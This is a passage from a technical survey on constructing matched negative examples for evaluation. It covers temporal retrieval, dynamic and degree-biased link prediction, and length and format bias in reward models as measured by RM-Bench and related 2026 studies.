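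To remove the clock, Chen paired moments from two steps of the same recording, each the same number of seconds after its step began. In one pair, both moments come 20.5 seconds in. One step has just ended and the other has 87 seconds to go. The kitchen and the person are the same as well. The test contains 931 such pairs, and these are the shares that each method ranked correctly:

| Method | Is the step complete? | Has a mistake occurred? |
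|---|---|---|
| elapsed time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| elapsed time and the step's typical duration | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| video model before training | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| video model after training on equal-time pairs | 0.90–0.92 | 0.75–0.77 |

Elapsed time scores 0.50 by construction, but the second row shows that matching on it did not remove every time cue. Twenty seconds is a long time for cracking an egg and a short time for simmering a sauce, so a model can still guess from the instruction and the elapsed time. The untrained model's 0.66 on completion is hardly better than the score of a rule that doesn't use the video, while the trained model's score is well above that rule's. When Chen swapped in a different recording, the share of mistake-free steps that the trained model confirmed in time dropped from 41.2% to 13.4%, which is more direct evidence that it uses the video.

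### When the period is part of the question

Matching negatives on date is wrong if the query is about a particular time. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a retrieval benchmark of 1,730 such queries from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. One is about how an event in the bitcoin network has changed since 2017. Good search results have to cover both the earlier and the later situation, and an article from 2015 doesn't help, however well it fits the topic.

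The negatives therefore need to match the query's topic but cover a different period. For each query, GPT-4o wrote a web search designed to find misleading results. Annotators ran the search and selected on-topic passages that didn't cover the required period or lacked the reasoning about time that the query needed.

The best of 12 retrievers had an NDCG of 32.0 for its top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. Its top ten covered 71.4% of the periods the queries required, as judged by a language model. These scores show that the benchmark is hard, but a low score can also result from missing the topic rather than confusing the periods, and some of the negatives are irrelevant for reasons other than their date. A cleaner test would pair each positive with a passage from the same source that reports the same statistic for a different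 year.

### Links that existed before

In dynamic link prediction, a model predicts which items will interact at a given time, for example which user will edit which Wikipedia page. The standard test compares each real link with a negative that has the same user and time but a random page. Users often return to the same pages, and a random user and page have usually never interacted, so a model can do well by memorizing past links.

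Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, measured this with EdgeBank, a baseline that is just a list of past links and predicts a link if the pair is on the list. One version keeps every link it has seen, and the other keeps only those from a recent window the same length as the test period.

If a share *r* of the positives and a share *f* of the negatives are on the list, EdgeBank's AUC is

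$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - f}{2}$$

This has the same form as the accuracy of the topic rule. With random negatives, *f* is often close to 0, so the AUC would be about 0.9 if 80% of a dataset's links are repeats. On the Wikipedia data, the version with unlimited memory scored 0.91.

Poursafaei and colleagues then used historical negatives, which are links that occurred in the training period but do not occur at the moment in question. To rank these correctly, a model has to know when a link will return. Here are the AUCs of three trained models and the two versions of EdgeBank on records of songs played, food trade between countries, and students' physical proximity:

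| Method | Songs, random → historical | Trade, random → historical | Proximity, random → historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAWN | 0.97 → 0.40 | 0.96 → 0.60 | 0.96 → 0.71 |
| TGN | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| JODIE | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.99 → 0.35 |
| EdgeBank, recent window | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.81 | 0.93 → 0.84 |
| EdgeBank, all links | 0.84 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.87 → 0.54 |

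CAWN's average AUC over the study's 13 datasets falls from 0.91 to 0.67, which moves it from first to fourth among seven methods. The recent-window EdgeBank rises from fourth to second, although its average drops from 0.76 to 0.74, and it beats every trained model on the trade data. A developer who used only random negatives would therefore have picked CAWN for the song data, where it does worse than chance at predicting which old links will return.

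The researchers also compared each trained model's results with those of the unlimited EdgeBank. CAWN's results correlated most closely with EdgeBank's, followed by JODIE's, and the performance of these two models dropped the most when the negatives changed. This supports the view that they relied on memory, though with only five models the pattern could be a coincidence. Another kind of negative uses links that first appeared during the test period, to test whether a model can handle the return of links it did not see in training.

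Historical negatives, however, are not matched to the positives on past occurrence. Nearly all of them have occurred before, while some of the positives are new, so past occurrence is now evidence that a pair is a negative. With *f* = 1 the formula gives *r*/2, so EdgeBank can't score above 0.5. A few scores in the study are slightly higher, which implies that some negatives were missing from its memory. On votes in the Canadian parliament, the unlimited EdgeBank scored 0.27. The opposite rule, which prefers pairs that have never interacted, would score 0.73, higher than four of the five trained models.

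To match on past occurrence, the evaluator should set *f* equal to *r*. If 70% of the positives are repeats, then 70% of the negatives should be old links that are currently absent, and 30% should be pairs that have never interacted. Matching each positive individually is even better, with a repeat compared to an absent old link and a first-time link compared to a pair that has never interacted, because the evaluator can then score the two kinds separately.

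### Shuffling the timestamps

A good score on historical negatives doesn't show whether a model uses the order of events or just counts them. One way to test this is to shuffle the timestamps of past events, which keeps the number of times each pair interacts but removes any information about when they did.

Karpov, Kuleshov and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Timestamp Permutations in Dynamic Link Prediction*, point out that shuffling can affect two things at once: what the model learns in training and what it reads as the history of each test case. They separated the two by combining both kinds of training with both kinds of history. These are the pairwise accuracies of a model called TCL on records of students using online course materials, with the same test pairs throughout:

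| Training data | Tested with true history | Tested with shuffled history |
|---|---|---|
| true order | 81.90% | 81.87% |
| shuffled order | 73.87% | 73.92% |

Training on the true order added about 8 points. Shuffling only the test history lowered the score by just 0.03 points, which could wrongly suggest that the model ignores time. Karpov and colleagues traced the small drop to the model's inputs. TCL reads only the last 20 interactions of each item, and newer, unshuffled events often filled those places. Shuffling left the input unchanged for 68.37% of test cases. Of the remaining cases, the ranking changed in only 2.77%, and gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

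The 8-point difference doesn't come entirely from the model reading event times. With the model's time encoding switched off in both training and testing, the true order still had a 3.64-point advantage. The order also determines which events are among the last 20 and affects the course of training. Results were similar for a second model, DyGFormer. Training on the true order added about 22 points, and using the true order in the test history added about 0.4, although shuffling had changed the input in 87.53% of cases.

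The choice of negatives can determine whether such a test detects the value of recency. Karpov and colleagues fitted a simple model to counts of past interactions, and a second model that also used the time since each last interaction. They trained each model on true and shuffled histories and measured how much more the second gained from the true order. On the course data, this extra gain was 33.9 points with historical negatives and 14.2 with random ones. On the Wikipedia data, it was 16.2 points with historical negatives and 1.6 with random ones. More than 95% of the random negatives in the Wikipedia data had never interacted with the user, so the model could reject them without using any timing information.

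### Drawing negatives in proportion to popularity

A network can have a popularity shortcut even if it contains no dates. Researchers usually test link prediction by hiding some links, drawing an equal number of unlinked pairs at random, and checking whether a method scores the hidden links higher. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this procedure favours nodes with a high degree, meaning items in the network that have many links. For example, someone with 50 friends appears in 50 friendships, so a random friendship is 50 times as likely to include them as to include someone with one friend, whereas the unlinked pairs are drawn without this bias.

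If *p(k)* is the share of nodes with degree *k*, then the share of nodes with that degree among the ends of real links is

$$p_{\text{pos}}(k) = \frac{k\,p(k)}{\langle k\rangle}$$

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average degree. Take an invented network of 1,000 people in which 100 have 50 friends each and 900 have five each. The popular people make up 10% of the network but 53% of the ends of friendships (5,000 of 9,500). A rule that multiplies the two people's degrees and predicts a link if the product is high would have an AUC of about 0.82, assuming that people choose friends without regard to popularity beyond these numbers.

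Aiyappa and colleagues tested this rule, known as preferential attachment, on 90 real networks. Its mean AUC was 0.83, which placed it 13th among 26 methods, one place ahead of a graph convolutional network, a type of neural network. They also derive how its score depends on the inequality of degrees. If the logarithm of degree follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the product is on average 2σ² higher for real links than for random pairs. The difference between one real link and one random pair has a standard deviation of 2σ. Dividing the first number by the second simplifies their result to

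$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. When everyone has the same degree, σ is 0 and the rule is at chance. At σ = 1 its AUC is already 0.84, and at σ = 2 it is 0.98.

Their remedy, degree-corrected sampling, gives the negatives the same preference for popular nodes:

1. Hide a random share of the links, for example a quarter. These are the positives.
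2. Write a list of nodes in which each node appears once for every link it has, so that a node with 50 links appears 50 times.
3. Draw two entries from this list at random.
4. Discard the pair if both entries are the same node, if the two nodes already have a link, or if the pair is already among the negatives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are as many negatives as positives.

With these negatives, preferential attachment's mean AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.54, and the method dropped to last place. Among the other methods, the graph convolutional network rose from 14th to second and the embedding method node2vec from 17th to fifth, while LPI fell from second to tenth. The correction also made the ranking agree better with how well the methods recommended links when they had to search the whole network.

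The remaining 0.04 above chance probably comes from step 4. Popular people are more likely to be friends already, so the procedure discards more of the pairs between them. In the invented network, it would discard about a quarter of all draws of two popular people, and the degree rule would still have an AUC of about 0.53. An evaluator can remove the rest of the cue by matching each negative to a specific positive with a similar product of degrees.

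### Which improvements survive the correction

Correcting for popularity matters most when improvements are small, because a slight bias towards popular nodes can produce them. For example, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, added a measure of each node's importance in the network to simple link predictors. These predictors count the neighbours two nodes share, so they give a score of zero to every pair without a common neighbour. The added measure raised the scores of pairs of important nodes. On eight networks, with all unlinked pairs as negatives, it improved the mean AUC of each of the seven predictors they tried by 0.001 to 0.009.

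They then repeated the test with degree-corrected negatives and kept everything else the same.

| Method | All unlinked pairs | Degree-corrected negatives |
|---|---|---|
| degree only | 0.774 | 0.508 |
| resource allocation, a shared-neighbour method | 0.922 | 0.853 |
| resource allocation with node importance added | 0.926 | 0.842 |

Six of the seven improvements turned into losses of 0.007 to 0.012. The seventh shrank to 0.0006 and was positive in only 22 of 40 test runs. A random sample of unlinked pairs, equal in number to the positives, gave almost the same results as using all unlinked pairs, so sample size does not explain the change. The importance measure was correlated with degree, and Zhang and Zhao conclude that much of the original gain came from raising the scores of well-connected pairs, which no longer helped once the negatives were as well connected as the positives.

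After the correction, the improved method's lead over the degree-only rule grew from 0.152 to 0.334. This is a weak result, because the correction had reduced the degree-only rule to chance, and the plain shared-neighbour method led it by slightly more. The useful comparison is with the plain method. Its AUC of 0.853 shows that shared neighbours help to predict links even when popularity does not.

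## Negatives matched on length and format

People who compare two chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one, and so do many of the reward models trained on their choices. Headings, lists and bold text have a similar effect. To test whether a reward model recognises correct answers, an evaluator therefore needs wrong answers with the same length and format as the correct ones. Length and format can be changed, unlike a paper's publication date or a node's number of links. A language model can rewrite almost any answer to be longer or plainer, so evaluators can make matched negatives instead of searching for them, as long as the rewriting changes nothing else.

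### Why preference data favour long answers

Raters can see at a glance that an answer is long and well organised, while checking its facts takes work. Longer answers often contain more of what the user wanted, so part of the preference for them may be reasonable. Taking the better responses from a stronger model can add to this preference, since GPT-4o and similar chatbots write detailed, formatted answers by default.

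The length imbalance in preference data is modest. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier count by Singhal and colleagues, in which the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Singhal and colleagues also found a much stronger link between length and score in reward models trained on such data.

The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why the bias grows. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of pairs and a reward model can't tell the responses apart in any other way. The loss is lowest if the model scores the longer response ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. This reduces the loss only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.673, but the model then picks the longer response in every pair, even though it wins only 60% of them. If one response contains a mistake that lowers its score by three points, a difference of 0.41 doesn't change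 the ranking. Length bias should therefore be most visible when the responses differ only slightly in content.

### Three remedies and what they assume

An evaluator can keep only the pairs whose responses have similar length and format, but those pairs may not be typical of the rest. For example, a refusal is rarely as long as a full answer, so the selection would remove most pairs that compare the two. An evaluator can discard fewer pairs by balancing them so that the longer response wins half the time. If the longer response wins 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, discarding 2,000 of those 6,000 leaves 8,000 pairs on which always picking the longer response scores 50%. But the positive might be 300 words longer than the negative in half of the remaining pairs and only 20 words shorter in the other half. A rule that picks the longer response when the difference is large and the shorter one when it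 is small would then still find the positive.

Alternatively, a language model can rewrite all the responses to a set length and style. This keeps every prompt and lets the evaluator compare the same answers in several styles. The method is valid only if rewriting changes neither the content nor the label. For example, a summary might leave out the one sentence that made an answer wrong, and the negative would then be as good as the positive.

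The third remedy is to keep the original pairs and estimate by regression how accurate the model would be if the lengths were equal:

$$P(\text{correct ranking}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here Δℓ is the length of the positive minus the length of the negative, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the model's results. The estimated accuracy at equal length is σ(*a*), and a positive *b* suggests that the model favours longer responses. The method assumes that accuracy follows this curve and that pairs with different values of Δℓ are otherwise alike. If few pairs contain two responses of similar length, the estimate is an extrapolation.

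### RM-Bench and its grid

RM-Bench uses rewriting to control for length and format, and the Schrödinger's cat example from Liu and colleagues shows why. The correct and wrong explanations differ by one word and scored 4.48 and 4.47. With an extra clause at the end about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, the wrong explanation scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives it a 54.5% probability of being preferred to the correct explanation. Measuring how much of the increase comes from length would also require scoring the correct explanation with the same extra clause, and the full benchmark includes such comparisons.

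For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers used prompting to produce a second version with factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and automatic checks identified a correct and an incorrect answer. The safety prompts include harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

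Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual output is detailed and formatted with Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to produce a detailed plain version, and summarised that to produce a concise one. With three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one, each prompt gives nine pairs:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
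|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct answer detailed and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

The easy, normal and hard accuracies are each the average of three cells. A rule that always picks the more elaborate style, and guesses when both are equally elaborate, would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. The opposite rule would score 0%, 50% and 100%. Both rules average 50%. A model that ignores style should have roughly the same accuracy at all three levels.

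Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. These are three of the results:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the best average, yet its hard accuracy was below 50%. It ranked three quarters of the normal pairs correctly, so it could often detect the better content, but it frequently scored a wrong answer higher when that answer was more elaborate. SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy of the 20 best models. Its easy accuracy was lower, however, which suggests a bias toward plainer answers that would look like a strength if only hard accuracy were measured.

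Skywork's hard accuracy was lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%). Its averages there were also low, at 60.6% and 54.5%, which suggests it had trouble judging the content. As in the Bradley–Terry example, a small preference for style can then decide many pairs.

Some reward models produce separate scores for correctness and verbosity, which should keep length out of the correctness score. Nemotron does this, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code and were clearly separated only in safety.

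Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher RM-Bench scores tend to yield better chatbots. Across four reward models, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the trained chatbots' performance on other tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. With only four reward models, neither figure is reliable.

### What the grid leaves unmatched

The average lengths show how well the rewriting worked. Each cell gives the length in tokens of the correct answers, then of the wrong ones.

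| Subject | Concise | Detailed | Detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

The lengths match closely in mathematics and code. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are 16% longer than the correct ones, perhaps because it takes more words to work an error into an explanation. A model that favours short answers therefore scores higher on those pairs, and one that favours long answers scores lower, even though both answers are nominally in the same style. The averages don't show how often the wrong answer is longer, so an evaluator should measure how accurate it is to always pick the shorter answer on the normal chat pairs.

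In chat, the formatted answers are over ten times as long as the concise ones, while in code they are only about 1.3 times as long. A hard pair in chat is therefore a more severe test of length bias than one in code. Removing the formatting also shortened the answers, although the instruction was to keep the content the same. The correct safety answers shrank from 385 to 172 tokens, which is too much for Markdown symbols alone to explain. The detailed and formatted versions therefore differ in length as well as format.

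The safety negatives for the 284 harmful requests also come from a different model. GPT-4o wrote the correct refusals, and a version of Llama without the usual safety training wrote the harmful answers. A reward model could separate them by recognising the source, though it may not need to, because a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer. Either way, these pairs don't test sensitivity to small differences. Skywork scored 95.7% in safety and no more than 69.5% in any other subject, so safety raised its average considerably.

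GPT-4o wrote both answers to each of the 157 harmless requests, using a cautious system prompt to produce a refusal as the negative. Refusals tend to be short, so the correct answer is probably the longer one for these requests and the shorter one for safety prompts that should be refused. The averages in the table would hide this difference, so evaluators should score length rules separately on the two kinds of prompt.

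### Scores published in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report RM-Bench results for other models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with AdaJudge | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% |
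| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The first row comes from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026). Results from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, the model FsfairX has an overall accuracy of 71.3% in Shinoda and colleagues' tests and 67.0% in Liu and colleagues' tests. Averaging over all prompts instead of over the four subjects would account for about three points of this difference. These models may not include the best one on RM-Bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the state of the art in resisting length and format bias is a series of models trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs.

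*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changes how a reward model turns its internal representation of a response into a score. It combines three summaries of the text, weighted according to the prompt, while a standard model uses only the last token's representation. On Phi-3.5-mini, this raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered accuracy on hard pairs by 13.6. The 5.8-point gain on normal pairs suggests that the model got better at judging content. It also relied more on style, which helped on easy pairs and hurt on hard ones.

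Wang and colleagues reduced the bias by reweighting the training data, a softer form of selection. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard pairs, then gave more weight to those that would improve the model's accuracy on hard pairs and lower it on easy ones. Retraining raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0 points. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the model was less influenced by style but no better at recognising correct content. Because the weights were based on RM-Bench itself, the improvement there isn't fully independent evidence. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

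The reweighting also caused accuracy to collapse on the harmless prompts that sound alarming, and the researchers traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs. After they set separate targets for each subject, overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose to 68.6%, with 52.6% on hard pairs, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped further, to 73.1%.

### Correcting for length by regression

A developer can also leave the training data alone and correct the scores of a finished reward model. Shinoda and colleagues compared two such corrections. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character, so a response that is 1,000 characters longer loses one point. The other method, locally weighted regression, assumes that each score is the sum of the response's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length:

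$$R(x,y) = R^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y))$$

It estimates *b* for a given length from the scores of responses of similar length, and subtracts it. These are the RM-Bench results for two reward models:

| Model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
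| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Regression nearly removed GRM's sensitivity to style. It overcorrected FsfairX, which went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones. Neither FsfairX's hard accuracy, which was high at 80.1%, nor its overall accuracy, which barely changed, reveals this overcorrection.

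Testing for length bias on pairs that nobody has rewritten is risky, as results for the same two models show. Shinoda and colleagues split the pairs in RewardBench by whether the better response was longer or shorter than the worse one. FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter, a clear sign of bias. For GRM, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%, so it looked unbiased. Yet on RM-Bench, the gap between easy and hard accuracy was 41 points for GRM and 39 for FsfairX.

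One reason could be that many RewardBench pairs differ so much in content that a preference for length rarely decides them. The pairs with a shorter winner may also be easier in other ways, which would offset the bias. A regression on the RewardBench pairs couldn't separate length from other differences correlated with it either. RM-Bench also varies Markdown along with length, so part of GRM's gap may come from formatting.

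Pooling responses to different prompts can also distort the length correction, because Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts have no common zero. Suppose one prompt asks for a definition, and responses of 50 and 100 words score 1 and 2 points. Another asks for an essay, and responses of 500 and 550 words also score 1 and 2. Within each prompt, 50 extra words are worth one point. A straight line fitted to all four responses rises by only about 0.01 points per 50 words, so subtracting it would leave almost all of the bias in place. If responses to prompts that call for long answers scored higher overall, the line would be too steep and the correction too strong. This could be why the regression overshot for FsfairX.

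Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, object similarly to pooled corrections and propose an alternative. They take long and short versions of correct solutions, find the direction in which the reward model's internal representations of the two differ on average, and remove that component before the model computes its score. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, a better result than the pooled regression's. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

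### Length and style corrections on leaderboards

Public leaderboards use regression to compare chatbots whose answers differ in length. On AlpacaEval, a language model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a reference chatbot. The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes between two answers. Its style control adds differences in length and Markdown formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

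$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\Delta f_k\right)$$

Each chatbot has a strength θ, Δ*f_k* is the difference between the two answers in the *k*-th style feature, and *γ_k* is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. The leaderboard ranks chatbots by θ, so it compares them as if their answers had the same style.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences labelled by GRM, with and without the length penalty, and tested the resulting chatbots on AlpacaEval:

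| Preferences labelled by | Average answer length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 2,193 characters | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,571 characters | 40.2% | 44.5% |

The penalty lowered the chatbot's ordinary win rate by 7 points and raised its length-controlled win rate by 7 points. Which figure matters more depends on whether the extra length is useful to readers. The length correction treats the entire effect of length as bias, so if longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, it also removes some of the credit for that information.

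### Rewriting one answer at a time

Although developers now try to remove length bias from their training data, Fein and colleagues found that it persists in current reward models, some of which favor shorter answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve each school mathematics problem in a set 100 times, then picked one correct and one wrong solution per problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The wrong solutions stayed the same, so a reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution just as often when it is long as when it is short.

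None of the five reward models did. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, ranked the short solutions at chance but usually preferred the long correct solution to the wrong one, probably only because it was longer. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. Their developers had selected the training data to avoid favouring long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

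The newer models' accuracy may also have dropped partly because the small model that expanded the solutions added mistakes or repetition, which a good reward model should penalise. Testing a long version of the wrong solution would help to check this. If a reward model simply penalises length, it should score the short correct solution above the long wrong one especially often.

The correlation between length and score would not have revealed the reversal. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that preferred concise answers, still had a positive correlation of 0.27 on RewardBench 2. The longer responses in that dataset may be better on average, or they may belong to prompts with higher scores.

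Fein and colleagues also tested stylistic features other than length. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Scores also correlated weakly with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in strength, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. An evaluator who takes positives and negatives from different models therefore can't assume that matching their length and format makes them equivalent.

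Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used rewrites to separate length from topic. They made three versions of each preferred response:

1. a longer version with the same content
2. a shorter version of that longer version, again with the same content
3. a longer version that drifts slightly off the topic

Comparing the first two versions tests for length bias. Both are rewrites, which reduces the risk that a reward model reacts to traces of rewriting, as it might if the longer version were compared with the original response. However, the short version has been rewritten twice. In RM-Bench, the formatted answers are GPT-4o's original output, the detailed plain answers have been rewritten once, and the concise answers have been rewritten twice, so the easy and hard pairs also differ in how often GPT-4o rewrote the answers.

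A reward model that ignores length should prefer each of the first two versions about half the time. An ordinary reward model split its choices 25% to 75%. Lu and colleagues also trained a modified model that gives extra weight to how well the prompt can be reconstructed from the response, and it split its choices 48% to 52%. In the other comparison, between a longer version that stayed on topic and one that drifted, the ordinary model preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the modified model.

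The improvement on topic is useful because a model could also become insensitive to length by becoming less sensitive to everything. But a good match between response and prompt isn't always desirable. The researchers note that a refusal to help with a harmful request can look off-topic, so they switched off the extra term for training pairs in which it strongly favoured the rejected response. The term also doesn't check facts, so it can favour a wrong answer that is on topic.

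### When the prompt asks for a style

All these tests treat style as irrelevant to the right answer, but users sometimes ask for a particular style. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the correct answer is the one whose style suits the prompt. For example, if the question is what armed robbery means, someone drafting legal documents needs a terse, formal definition, while someone preparing a workshop for teenagers needs a casual explanation with examples, so the right response for one is wrong for the other.

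Zhou and Li built 1,097 such sets. For each question, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A model then saw all four and wrote a prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. They checked mathematics and code answers for correctness and filtered the other responses for quality, so that the best response to each prompt would depend on style.

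The design balances length without making the responses equally long. Responses meant to be terse average 528 tokens, and those meant to be verbose average 1,117. Each response is the positive for its own prompt and a negative for the other three, so a model that always prefers the longest response, or ranks the four in any other fixed order, gets exactly half of the pairs right and picks the best of four 25% of the time.

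| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed order | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| random order | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| two chatbots trained with DPO | 54–55% | 30–31% | 56–59% |

The first two rows follow from the design, and the others show some of the 24 models and scoring methods in the study. The best scores are well above chance, so these models' rankings depend on the requested style. The two chatbots in the last row were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a chatbot to preferences without a separate reward model and lets researchers derive scores from its word probabilities. Their accuracy was close to chance, but they often gave the same ranking for all three phrasings,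 as one would expect if their rankings mostly reflect a fixed preference among the responses and depend little on the requested style.

Some language models scored below 50% when they graded each response separately from 1 to 10, with Llama 3.1 8B as low as 30%. The benchmark counts ties as errors, and models that grade in whole numbers produce many ties, so these scores can't be compared directly with the chance level of 50%.

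Using each response on both sides doesn't remove every shortcut. The models that wrote the prompts had seen the responses and might have reused words from them, so a rule that counts shared words could score above 50%. The evaluator can check this by scoring that rule on the same pairs. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and real users may ask for a style less clearly. For example, a user who wants a short answer often just asks a short question.

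## Checking the negatives for wrong labels and construction artifacts

A negative that closely resembles the positive may be just as good, and therefore wrongly labelled. It may also carry a recognisable trace of the process that produced it, or matching it to the positive on one feature may have unbalanced another. Evaluators should check for wrong labels first, because removing mislabelled negatives changes the balance of those that remain.

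### Why close negatives are often unlabelled positives

A random passage from a collection of millions almost never answers a given query, but a passage that a good retriever ranks second may well answer it. *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (2019) points out that mining hard negatives relies on each anchor having exactly one correct item. This is true when linking a name in a text to an encyclopedia entry, but not when searching for paraphrases or image captions.

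It isn't true of most search collections either. MS MARCO contains 8.8 million web passages and real queries from the Bing search engine. For each query, an annotator saw ten candidate passages from Bing's results and picked one that contained an answer. Annotators did not have to mark every such passage, or the best one, so 94% of the 6,980 development queries have only one labelled positive.

Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, had crowd workers compare these labelled positives with a neural ranker's top passage. That passage was unlabelled for 5,112 queries, and the workers preferred it to the labelled positive for 2,996 of them, or 59%. If an evaluator used the unlabelled passages as mined negatives, a judge with the workers' preferences would score 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

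Cai, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives*, trace the problem to pooling bias. Annotators see only a pool of items that some existing retriever selected, so relevant items outside the pool stay unlabelled. For a query and passage *x*, Cai and colleagues assume that

$$P(\text{labelled positive}\mid x) = P(\text{shown}\mid x)\cdot P(\text{relevant}\mid x)$$

Suppose a passage has a 50% chance of being relevant. If annotators had a 90% chance of seeing it, a missing label lowers that chance to 9%. If they had only a 2% chance of seeing it, a missing label lowers it only to 49%. A missing label is therefore weak evidence about passages that only a newer, stronger retriever can find. This calculation also assumes that annotators label every relevant passage they see. MS MARCO's annotators did not, so even the unlabeled passages they saw are not safe negatives.

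These false negatives can harm training. Cai and colleagues trained one reranker on negatives from BM25, a traditional word-matching retriever, and another on negatives from ANCE, a neural retriever that finds more of the labelled passages. When both rerankers sorted ANCE's results, the one trained on BM25's negatives had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.349, and the one trained on ANCE's had 0.340. They then trained another model to estimate how likely annotators were to have seen each passage, and gave more weight to negatives that the annotators had probably seen and passed over. This raised the score of the reranker trained on ANCE's negatives to 0.364.

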